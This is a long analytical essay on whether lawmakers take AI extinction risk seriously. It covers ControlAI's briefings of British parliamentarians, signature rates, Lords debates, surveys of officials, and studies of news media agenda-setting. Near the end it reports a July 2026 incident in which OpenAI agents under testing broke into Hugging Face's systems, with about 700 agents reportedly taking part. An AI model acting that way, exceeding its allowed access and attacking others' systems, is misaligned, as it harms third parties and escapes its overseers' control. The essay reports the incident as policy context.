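Most staff didn't dismiss extinction as science fiction, although Orpheus had expected them to. They had many other priorities and were grateful to anyone who would explain what a language model was. Some were already worried about something like Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Staff also asked about deepfakes and how to regulate AI without losing to China.

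Few of them planned to do anything about extinction, and they were often glad that somebody else was working on it. About 10% of offices were considering introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help advance a bill.

The meetings are weaker evidence of what staff think about superintelligence itself, because Orpheus usually mentioned it as one item in a longer list of dangers. Staff who agreed that AI threatened global security may have had another danger in mind, such as hacking.

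### What British parliamentarians asked

ControlAI, the campaign group that paid for popular YouTube videos, was blunter with British lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the meetings she held for the group between late 2024 and May 2025. Roughly a third were with MPs, a third with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them to staff alone.

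She estimates that 80 to 85% of the first group were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of them occasionally used a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. This is her impression, since she didn't test anyone. The share among all parliamentarians may be higher, because she first sought out those interested in AI.

Their doubts were mostly practical. Some suspected that technology bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assumed that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would stop it. Others thought the task was hopeless, since governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Another interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

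García Martínez found signs that lawmakers feared looking foolish, though she doesn't describe anyone calling the subject fringe to her face. When ControlAI first showed staffers and MPs a statement for parliamentarians to sign, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters thought they were taking a bigger risk. After 40 or 50 people had signed, the rest came more easily. Some later signers may have agreed all along but waited for others to go first, while some may have trusted colleagues who had already signed.

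Lawmakers did have more urgent things to do, but García Martínez mentions constituents' problems, such as a bus service that doesn't get people to work, rather than copyright or energy. An MP typically has three to five staff, and many of them spend most of their time on such problems. Hilgartner and Bosk described this kind of competition for attention, which would exist even if AI had no near-term problems.

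One near-term issue, sexual deepfakes, seems to have helped her. She says they led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing laws were adequate and to want to know more about AI. She isn't a neutral judge of this, but crediting events with part of her progress doesn't make ControlAI look better.

### Why the briefers' accounts need discounting

The people in these meetings had chosen to attend. About 42% of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, or roughly 59, were with MPs or their staff. The Commons has 650 members, so more than nine in ten MPs hadn't had one of these briefings by February 2026. Some may never have seen the invitation, and others presumably saw it and weren't interested.

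Politeness also makes it hard to tell what lawmakers and their staff think of a briefing. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians don't tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time, and Orpheus says the same of congressional staff. Both briefers tried to allow for this by looking at what people did afterwards, such as introducing them to a colleague. This is sensible, but an introduction doesn't always show interest, because a busy politician may also make one to get rid of a visitor.

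Finally, ControlAI needs donors, and Andrea (2026), summarising the group's results on its behalf, ends by inviting them to get in touch. The accounts may still be true, and García Martínez includes plenty that a fundraiser would leave out. But they are more reliable as evidence of lawmakers' ignorance than of their agreement, because a campaigner has less to gain from reporting that most lawmakers barely know what AI is.

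### What a signature means

By March 2026, more than 110 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement. By 5 May, 125 had signed, 93 of whom sat in Westminster.

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models.

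Signatories therefore don't claim that AI could kill everyone, only that eminent people have said so. The sentence about security is a serious claim, but a person could accept it while doubting that anyone will ever build a superintelligence. The Labour government had already promised the rules, so a Labour MP could sign without disagreeing with the party. The text doesn't mention a ban, although ControlAI wants one.

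A signature does show that a lawmaker was willing to be publicly associated with talk of extinction.

An assessment by lgonza and a co-author concludes that ControlAI recruited supporters about as fast as any campaign they compared it with. The assessment isn't independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

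They report that about 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after a meeting, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported in 2025. They also put the signatories at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but they seem to have counted signatories from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures while dividing by the membership of Westminster alone. The share of MPs is a cleaner measure, at about 7%. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs.

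The comparison with other campaigns also looks different when it covers only MPs.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on AI and superintelligence | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

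(The last column is calculated from the assessment's own figures.)

By this measure, ControlAI was level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. Its result is still impressive, because it had about three people working on a subject few MPs had heard of, while Europe and the climate had been in the news for decades. It did much better in the Lords, where it won over about 46 peers in 16 months, while Zero Hour needed five and a half years to win over 54. Peers have no constituents to serve or answer to, which may make it easier for them to take up an unfamiliar cause.

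### Debates in London and Ottawa

The House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence in January 2026. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces the parliamentary record. He asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction and to stop anyone from developing it in Britain.

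Other speakers raised different problems. Baroness Kidron, who had led the copyright revolt the year before, called the risk of AI outgrowing its creators "a fundamental question of our time" and then spoke mostly about Britain's dependence on American technology firms. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and talked about power cuts. Baroness Foster discussed teddy bears that talk as well as superintelligence. Baroness Cass was also worried about chatbots and children but said superintelligence worried her more.

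Near-term issues took up part of a debate meant to be about superintelligence. But those issues also gave Kidron and Foster a reason to attend, and both treated near-term problems and superintelligence as part of the same failure to regulate.

In the second debate, on 29 January, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked for an international moratorium, and Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford supported him (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable and said that general-purpose AI was still at the lowest of five levels on a Google DeepMind scale. He wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to test companies' models. Lord Stevenson hoped the government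 had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

These peers agreed that the subject deserved a debate, but on almost nothing else. Their speeches are not evidence that concern arose separately from ControlAI's briefings. Fairfax and Hunt both thanked the group for its help. García Martínez's 2025 post had recommended two memorable points: that AI is "grown, not built", and that Anthropic's chief executive had guessed that people understand perhaps 3% of how it works. Foster made the first on 8 January and Lord Goldsmith made the second. Cass left out some of her quotations because other peers had already used them.

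Ministers were less moved, and on 26 January the government's position was that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February, a minister told peers that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The request for a moratorium came between those dates, and the minister answered that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

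In Canada, Andrea writes, ControlAI's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Of the seven witnesses Andrea names, two came from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute and one from MIRI, all of which campaign against superintelligence. The hearings are good evidence that Canadian legislators were willing to listen to these campaigners, but not that they agreed.

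### A survey without campaigners

Local officials are a useful check because hardly any of this would interest them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. CivicPulse, a non-profit polling organisation, drew both samples at random from officials of counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents.

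The share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. But the officials' expectations of what AI would do between 2025 and 2050 did not change significantly. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 48% fewer jobs. A majority (56%) thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely.

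So officials became much keener on regulation without becoming noticeably more pessimistic. This is also a reason for caution about ControlAI's signatures, since the statement asks for regulation and some people may have signed mainly to support that.

The officials' self-assessment supports García Martínez's impression that politicians know little about AI. In the survey, 54% didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how, in 2026, American politicians and their staff still know less about AI than they need to know to regulate it.

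The survey has other limits. None of the questions Hatz and colleagues report was about extinction or loss of control. Different people answered each year, and local officials may not think like members of Congress.

### What members of Congress have said in public

*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, January 2026) used an AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. A second model then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on China. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as a person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

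The search in *What Washington Says About AGI* found no substantial quotations from 151 members of Congress. The paper names 21 members, from both parties, who took AGI seriously. Seven were mainly worried about losing a race with China. The other 14, about 3% of Congress, had expressed at least some concern about safety, though the evidence for a few of them was thin.

A language model produced the scores, with nobody to correct it, and zroe1 admits that they are noisy. A journalist's similar project suggests how noisy they may be. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the reporter found enough material to classify only 256 members as positive, critical or mixed. She then emailed every member to ask whether she had got it right. Staff for several Democrats objected to the word "critical", and the final list had a dozen fewer Democrats in that category.

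NOTUS found a clear party split on AI, with nearly 70% of Republicans positive and nearly 60% of Democrats critical, but zroe1 found no obvious split over AGI. These results are compatible because a Republican can take AGI very seriously and conclude that America has to build it first.

Lawmakers' public statements also don't always reflect their beliefs. One reader of the review, who worked in politics, warned that a lawmaker can say they are concerned about an issue and then vote against every bill on it. Lawmakers can also be more worried than their public record suggests. According to NOTUS, Nancy Pelosi privately told a new colleague in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face.

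### Deepfakes, energy and destruction in one room

On 16 April 2026 a House subcommittee invited AI executives and academics to a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes members raising the issues that bothered them most. One asked about pornographic deepfakes, and another about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy use. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

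The witnesses took the question seriously. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill people but wanted the government to pay for safety research. Many members were also openly worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its hacking ability.

Participants in this roundtable discussed extinction despite their near-term worries. But nobody had to choose which problem to address in a bill, so the meeting was an easy test of whether near-term issues crowd out extinction.

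Neither Crane nor Greg Casar, who proposed the ban on superintelligence with Sanders in September, is on the January list of 21 members. Either the model missed them or their interest was new. Either way, 3% is too low for the autumn.

### How far the concern extends, and how deep it goes

That 3%, like the 7% of MPs who signed ControlAI's statement, is better read as a minimum, because lawmakers were counted only if they spoke up or signed something. Few members of the public have done either, and the pollsters who found that majorities of Americans see a risk to humanity asked everybody in their samples. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore doesn't show that politicians are far less worried than the public. A private survey that put the pollsters' question to legislators would probably find many more who were worried.

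The concern crosses party lines and extends well beyond San Francisco. By spring 2026, Conservative and Labour peers and a Republican from Arizona shared it, and a Green sceptic was willing to debate it. It was still a minority interest, but too widespread for "fringe" to describe it well.

Lawmakers' concern about superintelligence looks shallow judging by what they did next. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It had 11 co-sponsors, about a quarter of the number of MPs who had signed the statement by May. Even the co-sponsors didn't have to believe in superintelligence to back the amendment, since the powers would also cover large-scale disruption to infrastructure.

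The ministers who could have acted on concerns about superintelligence heard mostly from industry and its allies. According to lgonza and a co-author, the technology department's ministers held at least 314 AI-related meetings with these groups between late 2024 and the end of 2025, or about five a week, and none with ControlAI.

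## Whether news coverage changes what lawmakers attend to

A front-page story can reach all lawmakers on the same morning, while lobbyists and campaigners reach them one meeting at a time. News coverage of AI often increases around the time politicians start talking about it, but it is hard to tell which caused which.

Reporters covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, and Senator Sanders later cited incidents of this kind to justify his bill to ban superintelligence. The coverage may have prompted him to act, but his staff could also have heard about the attack from OpenAI or from campaigners, and he might have introduced the same bill without the coverage. Lawmakers can also prompt coverage themselves, as Sanders did when the *Los Angeles Times* reported on his unveiling of the bill.

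A link between news coverage and political attention has at least three possible explanations, all of which can apply in the same week: coverage leads politicians to take up an issue, politicians' words and actions generate coverage, or some event prompts both.

### Why politicians react to the news

*The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of media influence on politicians outside election campaigns. Almost half found a strong influence, while four found hardly any. Walgrave and Van Aelst thought the results differed largely because the studies measured different things.

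The studies that found news coverage had a strong influence were about "symbolic" agendas, meaning what politicians say in speeches and press releases. Studies of laws and budgets found much less influence. This makes sense, because a minister can give a speech about AI the day after an alarming headline, but changing the law takes votes, staff and usually years.

Politicians follow the news closely and, like other people, tend to assume that a prominent story is important. They also use the media to communicate with each other. But Walgrave and Van Aelst think politicians react mainly because they treat coverage as a guide to what voters care about. If a senator believes that a story about rogue AI will frighten her voters, she has a reason to respond even if none of them has read it.

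The media probably have more influence on some kinds of issue than others. Politicians may depend more on the news for problems they can't observe themselves, and for new ones on which they haven't taken a position. Bad news may also have more effect, because people expect politicians to do something about it. Superintelligence fits all three descriptions.

It does worse on some of the other conditions that Walgrave and Van Aelst suggest. Stories seem to have more influence if they are unambiguous and point to a solution, and if some official is clearly responsible for the problem. Stories about superintelligence are full of ifs, and the experts in them disagree about what to do. A story about electricity bills near a data centre has an easier time, since readers can see the problem and a regulator already sets the rates. (These conditions are mostly hypotheses, and some come from research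 on the public.)

On this account, news about superintelligence should lead to speeches more readily than laws. The British Parliament held debates on superintelligence in January 2026 and passed no law on it, which fits. But several speakers used material from ControlAI's briefings, so the briefings are a better explanation for the debates than news coverage is.

Most of the studies of election campaigns that Walgrave and Van Aelst reviewed found that the media had little or no influence on what parties talked about. Parties hold daily briefings and stage events during a campaign, so reporters tend to follow the parties' agenda. If AI coverage and candidates' speeches about AI both increased before the American elections of November 2026, the candidates may well have prompted the coverage.

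### Who moves first

If coverage influences lawmakers, it should come before their reaction. Researchers can test this by checking whether yesterday's news helps to predict what politicians talk about today, after allowing for what they were already talking about. A simple version of the model is

$$C_t = a + bC_{t-1} + dN_{t-1} + e_t$$

where *C* is Congress's attention to an issue on day *t*, *N* is the media's attention to it, and *e* is whatever the model can't explain. If *d* is above zero, more news on one day predicts more attention from Congress on the next. Swapping *C* and *N* tests whether Congress leads the media.

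Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used a fuller version of this model, with data from each of the previous seven days. They collected 651,116 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from 36 large news outlets and several samples of the public. They used an algorithm to sort the tweets by topic, then compared how much attention each group paid to 46 political issues, none of which was AI.

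Changes in the media's attention predicted later changes in Congress's attention more strongly than the reverse. Members of Congress also followed their own party's supporters more than the general public. A one-day rise of 10 percentage points in supporters' attention to an issue predicted a total of about 3 points of extra attention from their party's members over the next 15 days. The same rise among the general public predicted about 2 points from Democrats and 1.5 from Republicans.

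CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports a similar result for American state legislators, who responded more to politically engaged partisans in their states. If the same is true of AI, the majorities who tell pollsters that it threatens humanity may influence lawmakers less than a smaller number of committed party supporters would.

Barberá and colleagues call their results descriptive, because something they didn't measure could have driven both news coverage and lawmakers' attention. Timing can also be misleading. Suppose a newspaper previews a committee hearing on Monday and its members tweet about the hearing on Wednesday. The news came first, but the committee members would have tweeted about the hearing anyway.

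### Three years of messages about AI

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied similar methods to AI. He collected three sets of data covering 2017 to 2019:

- 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI
- 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress
- 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence

Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million tweets in those years, and roughly one in 750 was about AI. Only 291 members tweeted about it.

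Schiff then looked for three ways of framing AI. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame covers problems such as bias and privacy, and the competition frame is about rivalry with other countries, especially China. He wrote a list of words for each frame and assigned each tweet or article to every frame whose words it contained. He checked the lists against 1,000 tweets from the public and 1,000 from Congress that he had classified by hand, and they performed fairly well.

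Finally, he added up the messages for each week and tested whether Congress sent more of them in weeks with more *Times* coverage. His models allowed for trends and for one week's messages affecting the next. He measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, which is roughly how far a typical week differs from the average. He also ran the test in reverse, with coverage as the outcome.

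| Frame | Change in Congress's messages with more *Times* coverage | P | Change in *Times* articles with more messages from Congress | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | +13.1% | 0.024 | +8.5% | 0.01 |
| Innovation | +18.0% | 0.012 | +9.0% | 0.003 |
| Ethics | +13.6% | 0.079 | +6.1% | 0.119 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.736 | +1.2% | 0.74 |

The first figure is smaller than it sounds. A rise of 13.1% amounts to 0.87 of a message a week from the whole of Congress. (Schiff calculates the percentage from an average of 6.66 messages a week. But 1,477 messages over three years would average about 9.5 a week, which would make the rise about 9%.)

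The table also can't show whether the coverage or the messages came first, because it compares the two within the same week. A new executive order on AI, for example, could produce a dozen articles and a dozen tweets within days, even if no reporter read the tweets and no member of Congress read the articles. When Schiff used one group's messages to predict those of another group one, two or three weeks later, the effects shrank and were no longer significant.

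Schiff also built a model that included Congress, the *Times* and the public, using data from the two previous weeks. In that model, he couldn't distinguish the newspaper's effect on Congress from zero. But the model could have missed an effect, because it compared whole weeks and lawmakers who respond to a story usually do so within days. He had to use weeks because members of Congress rarely tweeted about AI.

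Public tweets had a stronger link with Congress. A one-standard-deviation increase in them was associated with 22.4% more messages from Congress in the same week, and the link remained in the three-way model. Barberá and colleagues found that Congress responds only weakly to the general public, but that the attentive public has some influence. Schiff's "public" was people who used the hashtag #AI, which is closer to the attentive public, so the two studies may not conflict.

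### Did the framing matter?

Schiff concluded that policymakers may listen to the public and the media only when they emphasise the economic side of AI. At least for the media, his figures only weakly support the claim that an economic emphasis is necessary.

The effect was statistically significant for innovation and not for ethics, but that doesn't mean the two effects differ significantly from each other. More coverage went with 0.41 extra messages a week about innovation and 0.27 about ethics. The P values imply standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.15. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is

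$$\frac{0.41-0.27}{\sqrt{0.16^2+0.15^2}}\approx 0.6$$

standard errors, when it would normally have to be about 2 to count as significant. Lawmakers could easily have responded to both kinds of coverage equally.

The innovation frame is also a poor measure of what the *Times* was emphasising. Schiff's list of innovation words includes "growth" and "invest" but also "pace", "rise" and words beginning with "chang". A long article is very likely to contain at least one word on the list, and 90% of the *Times* articles did. So the result for innovation coverage mostly reflects AI coverage of any kind. Tweets are much shorter, so the word lists work better on them.

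The study has no separate frame for superintelligence. The ethics list includes "threat", "fear", "humanity" and "human control", so an article about AI wiping out humanity would usually have counted as ethics, along with articles about privacy and biased hiring software. Schiff mentions that other researchers had used "Killer Robots" and "Threat to Humanity" frames, but he chose three broad ones partly to keep the analysis simple.

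His weekly models would also tend to miss slow changes. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of Congress's AI messages that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, and the share of *Times* articles that did so rose from about 70% to more than 90%. Most of the models remove long-term trends, because any two things that grow over three years will look related. But if years of stories about biased algorithms gradually persuaded lawmakers to care about ethics, removing the trend would also remove most of that effect.

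Over the same period, the share of Congress's AI messages that dealt with competition grew from almost zero to about a quarter, so lawmakers' growing interest in ethics didn't stop them from becoming more interested in China. Both could grow because AI was still a minor subject in Congress.

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that broad statements about ethics in American AI policy often failed to lead to specific solutions. He also found that events raising social and ethical concerns received minimal attention on the policy agenda compared with economic and geopolitical ones. This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's distinction between what politicians say and what they do.

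### Emails to 7,300 offices

An experiment can test whether messages change what lawmakers attend to, because the researchers decide who gets which message. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest, for comparison, described the think tank's background. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

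According to The Living Library, a website that reposted a summary of the study, one of the stories was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in a legislator's office clicked on a link to more material, registered for a webinar on AI or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, both compared with information about the think tank's background. The researchers concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information. Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and competition frames.

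These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the background email, a 34% increase would mean about 13 engaging with the story. A click is also weak evidence of a legislator's interest, because it takes a few seconds and an aide may have made it without mentioning the email to the legislator. Registering for a webinar is a better sign of interest, but it takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

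The equal result for the two frames is still some evidence against the idea that lawmakers ignore AI unless someone connects it to economic or strategic advantage. It is more reliable on this point than Schiff's time series because the researchers controlled which office received which message. But they tested an email, and news coverage may work differently. A legislator can delete an email unnoticed, whereas voters and colleagues may have seen the same article and expect a response. If Walgrave and Van Aelst are right that politicians mostly react to what they think voters have noticed, news could have more influence than a private message with the same content.

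Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with both kinds of message. So did offices in more professional legislatures, where members typically have more staff and better pay. The first result fits the idea that politicians are easier to influence on new issues. Alternatively, offices in more experienced states may already have known the information in the emails.

### Can these results be applied to superintelligence?

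The time series and the experiment both predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The time series ended in 2019. Schiff and Schiff published their experiment in 2023, but *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a follow-up survey sent to legislators in December 2021, so the experiment must have taken place before then.

Jacobson and colleagues found that early AI bills in state legislatures often attracted support from both parties, partly because neither party had a settled position on AI. A bill's supporters could attach it to an existing policy area where the parties were not already fighting. This has become harder since 2022, as AI has become linked to partisan issues and lobbying has become better organised. A Republican and a Democrat who read the same article about AI in 2026 may therefore react more differently than they would have in 2019.

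Neither earlier study tested a message about superintelligence. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, the email about ethics could use a real person's wrongful arrest. Someone writing about superintelligence at the time would have had only thought experiments and a few laboratory results. By the autumn of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face could have supplied a true story, and Engagious found that an account of it horrified many people in its focus groups. A similar experiment with legislators could compare that story with an expert's estimate of extinction risk and with a story about electricity bills.

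Measuring the influence of news coverage would take a different kind of study, such as one that uses accidents of timing. Suppose scientists issue two similar warnings about AI a few months apart, and a film star's arrest pushes the second off the front pages. The arrest has nothing to do with AI and takes up no time in Congress, so if lawmakers say much less about the second warning, the missing coverage is a likely reason. Researchers would need many such cases, because two warnings are never exactly alike.

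### A TIME article and a Tom Cruise film

People often cite two stories from 2023 as examples of the media putting superintelligence on the political agenda. In March, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that pausing AI development wasn't enough and that governments should shut it down. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary about this prediction at her daily briefing.

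A reporter mentioned the article at the White House, which shows that it influenced another journalist. But press secretaries have to deal with whatever reporters ask, so the exchange is not evidence that anybody in the administration became more worried or changed a policy.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that while at Camp David, Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI that has escaped human control. Reed suggested that the film had given the president more to worry about.

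This is better evidence of an effect on a politician's thinking, since it comes from someone who worked with him. But Reed spoke as if Biden might well have been concerned already, and the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to a meeting in May, two months before the film came out. Reed also said Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how AI could clone a voice. In Reed's account, these near-term problems and the film's rogue AI both added to the president's worries.

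## What happened to attention after the warnings of 2023 and 2026

Several public warnings about advanced AI appeared in the spring of 2023, and President Biden's executive order came seven months after the first. A second, louder wave of warnings followed in 2026. Each wave is a rough natural test of the distraction hypothesis, because talk of extinction rose so suddenly that any loss of attention to present harms should have shown up soon afterwards. The tests are rough because AI was also improving quickly, which gave people new reasons to think about every kind of AI problem.

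### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* appeared on 29 March. In early May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology's dangers. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May, and its signatories included Hinton, Altman and Amodei.

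The laboratories did not pause, but governments moved fairly quickly. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including one to let outsiders test their models. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

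The executive order gave near-term issues a lot of attention, covering bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the testing of powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts money and legislators' attention from existing ones. She still called the order "quite comprehensive".

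The summit fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international talks were better suited to dealing with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This division of labour is reasonable, since a country can regulate a biased hiring program by itself but can't stop a dangerous system built abroad. It works only if governments do address the other problems at home.

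### Five indicators of distraction

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher posted an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum that examined whether the warnings had drawn attention away from current harms. The researcher used five indicators and said none was conclusive.

| Indicator | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | The executive order covered present harms, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy | Introducing a bill takes little of Congress's time |
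| Google searches | Interest rose for 11 of 14 harms, critics and organisations | Interest in AI of every kind was rising |
| Twitter followers | Critics who focus on present harms gained followers at least as fast as before | People may follow a critic to watch the argument |
| Grants | Two big foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms | Foundations may have made some decisions before the warnings |
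| Environmentalism | No clear sign that climate change distracted people from air pollution | A comparison with another field isn't evidence about AI |

The searches are the most informative of these. The researcher tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of the general AI boom, using a model that in simple form amounts to

$$H_t = a + bX_t + cA_t + e_t$$

*H* is search interest in a present harm, or in a person or group that works on one. *X* is search interest in existential risk, *A* is search interest in AI generally, and *e* is everything else. If *b* is negative, people searched less for the harm, person or group when they searched more for existential risk, after accounting for interest in AI generally.

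For copyright, *b* was −0.3 standard deviations (95% range −0.44 to −0.10), a fall that would take a typical week down to about the 38th percentile. The researcher named copyright as the one possible exception to a reassuring picture, but the figure for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, and its range (−0.24 to −0.02) also excluded zero. Only two of the other 12 ranges excluded zero, and both were positive. They were for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype.

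So interest seems to have fallen in two subjects and risen in a critic and a campaign group. This could be because journalists writing about extinction asked the critics for comment, which made the critics better known but told readers little about the harms they study.

The copyright result may not mean much, though. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, more than searches for any other topic in the analysis, but most people who search for the word aren't thinking about AI. The negative *b* could also be a coincidence of timing. Talk of extinction peaked in the spring, and a group of well-known novelists sued OpenAI in September. If the lawsuit led people to search for copyright, those searches would have risen after talk of extinction had faded, without either affecting the other.

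The grants show no sign that the warnings hurt work on near-term AI issues. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year, though nobody knows what it would have given without the warnings.

The indicators make it very unlikely that interest in present harms collapsed. But interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the indicators cover only about half a year. The researcher disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The search topics didn't include jobs or energy, though jobs stayed in the news because Hollywood's writers were on strike from May to September, partly over AI.

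### From Bletchley to Paris

Existential risk itself lost attention first. Searches for it had fallen back by the time of the forum analysis, as Downs would have expected. Politicians took longer to lose interest. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three weeks later France hosted the successor to the Bletchley meeting and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

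When superintelligence lost attention, near-term issues mostly lost it too, whereas they should have gained it if they had been crowding superintelligence out. Trump's revocation removed Biden's provisions on bias and workers along with those on dangerous models, and the British government announced that its renamed institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Attention moved to economic growth and competition with China. Copyright was an exception, at least in Britain, where Kidron's amendments were already on their way through Parliament.

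Downs also expected institutions created during an alarm to outlive it, as the British institute and its American counterpart did. Both were created in November 2023. Both dropped "safety" from their names, the American one a few months after the British one, but they were still testing models when the next alarm came.

### July to September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI later reported that it had traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. A letter from AI company employees followed on 28 July. On 26 August METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

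On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The *Wall Street Journal* ran his story and CNN interviewed him the same day. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed the next day that the danger was real and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

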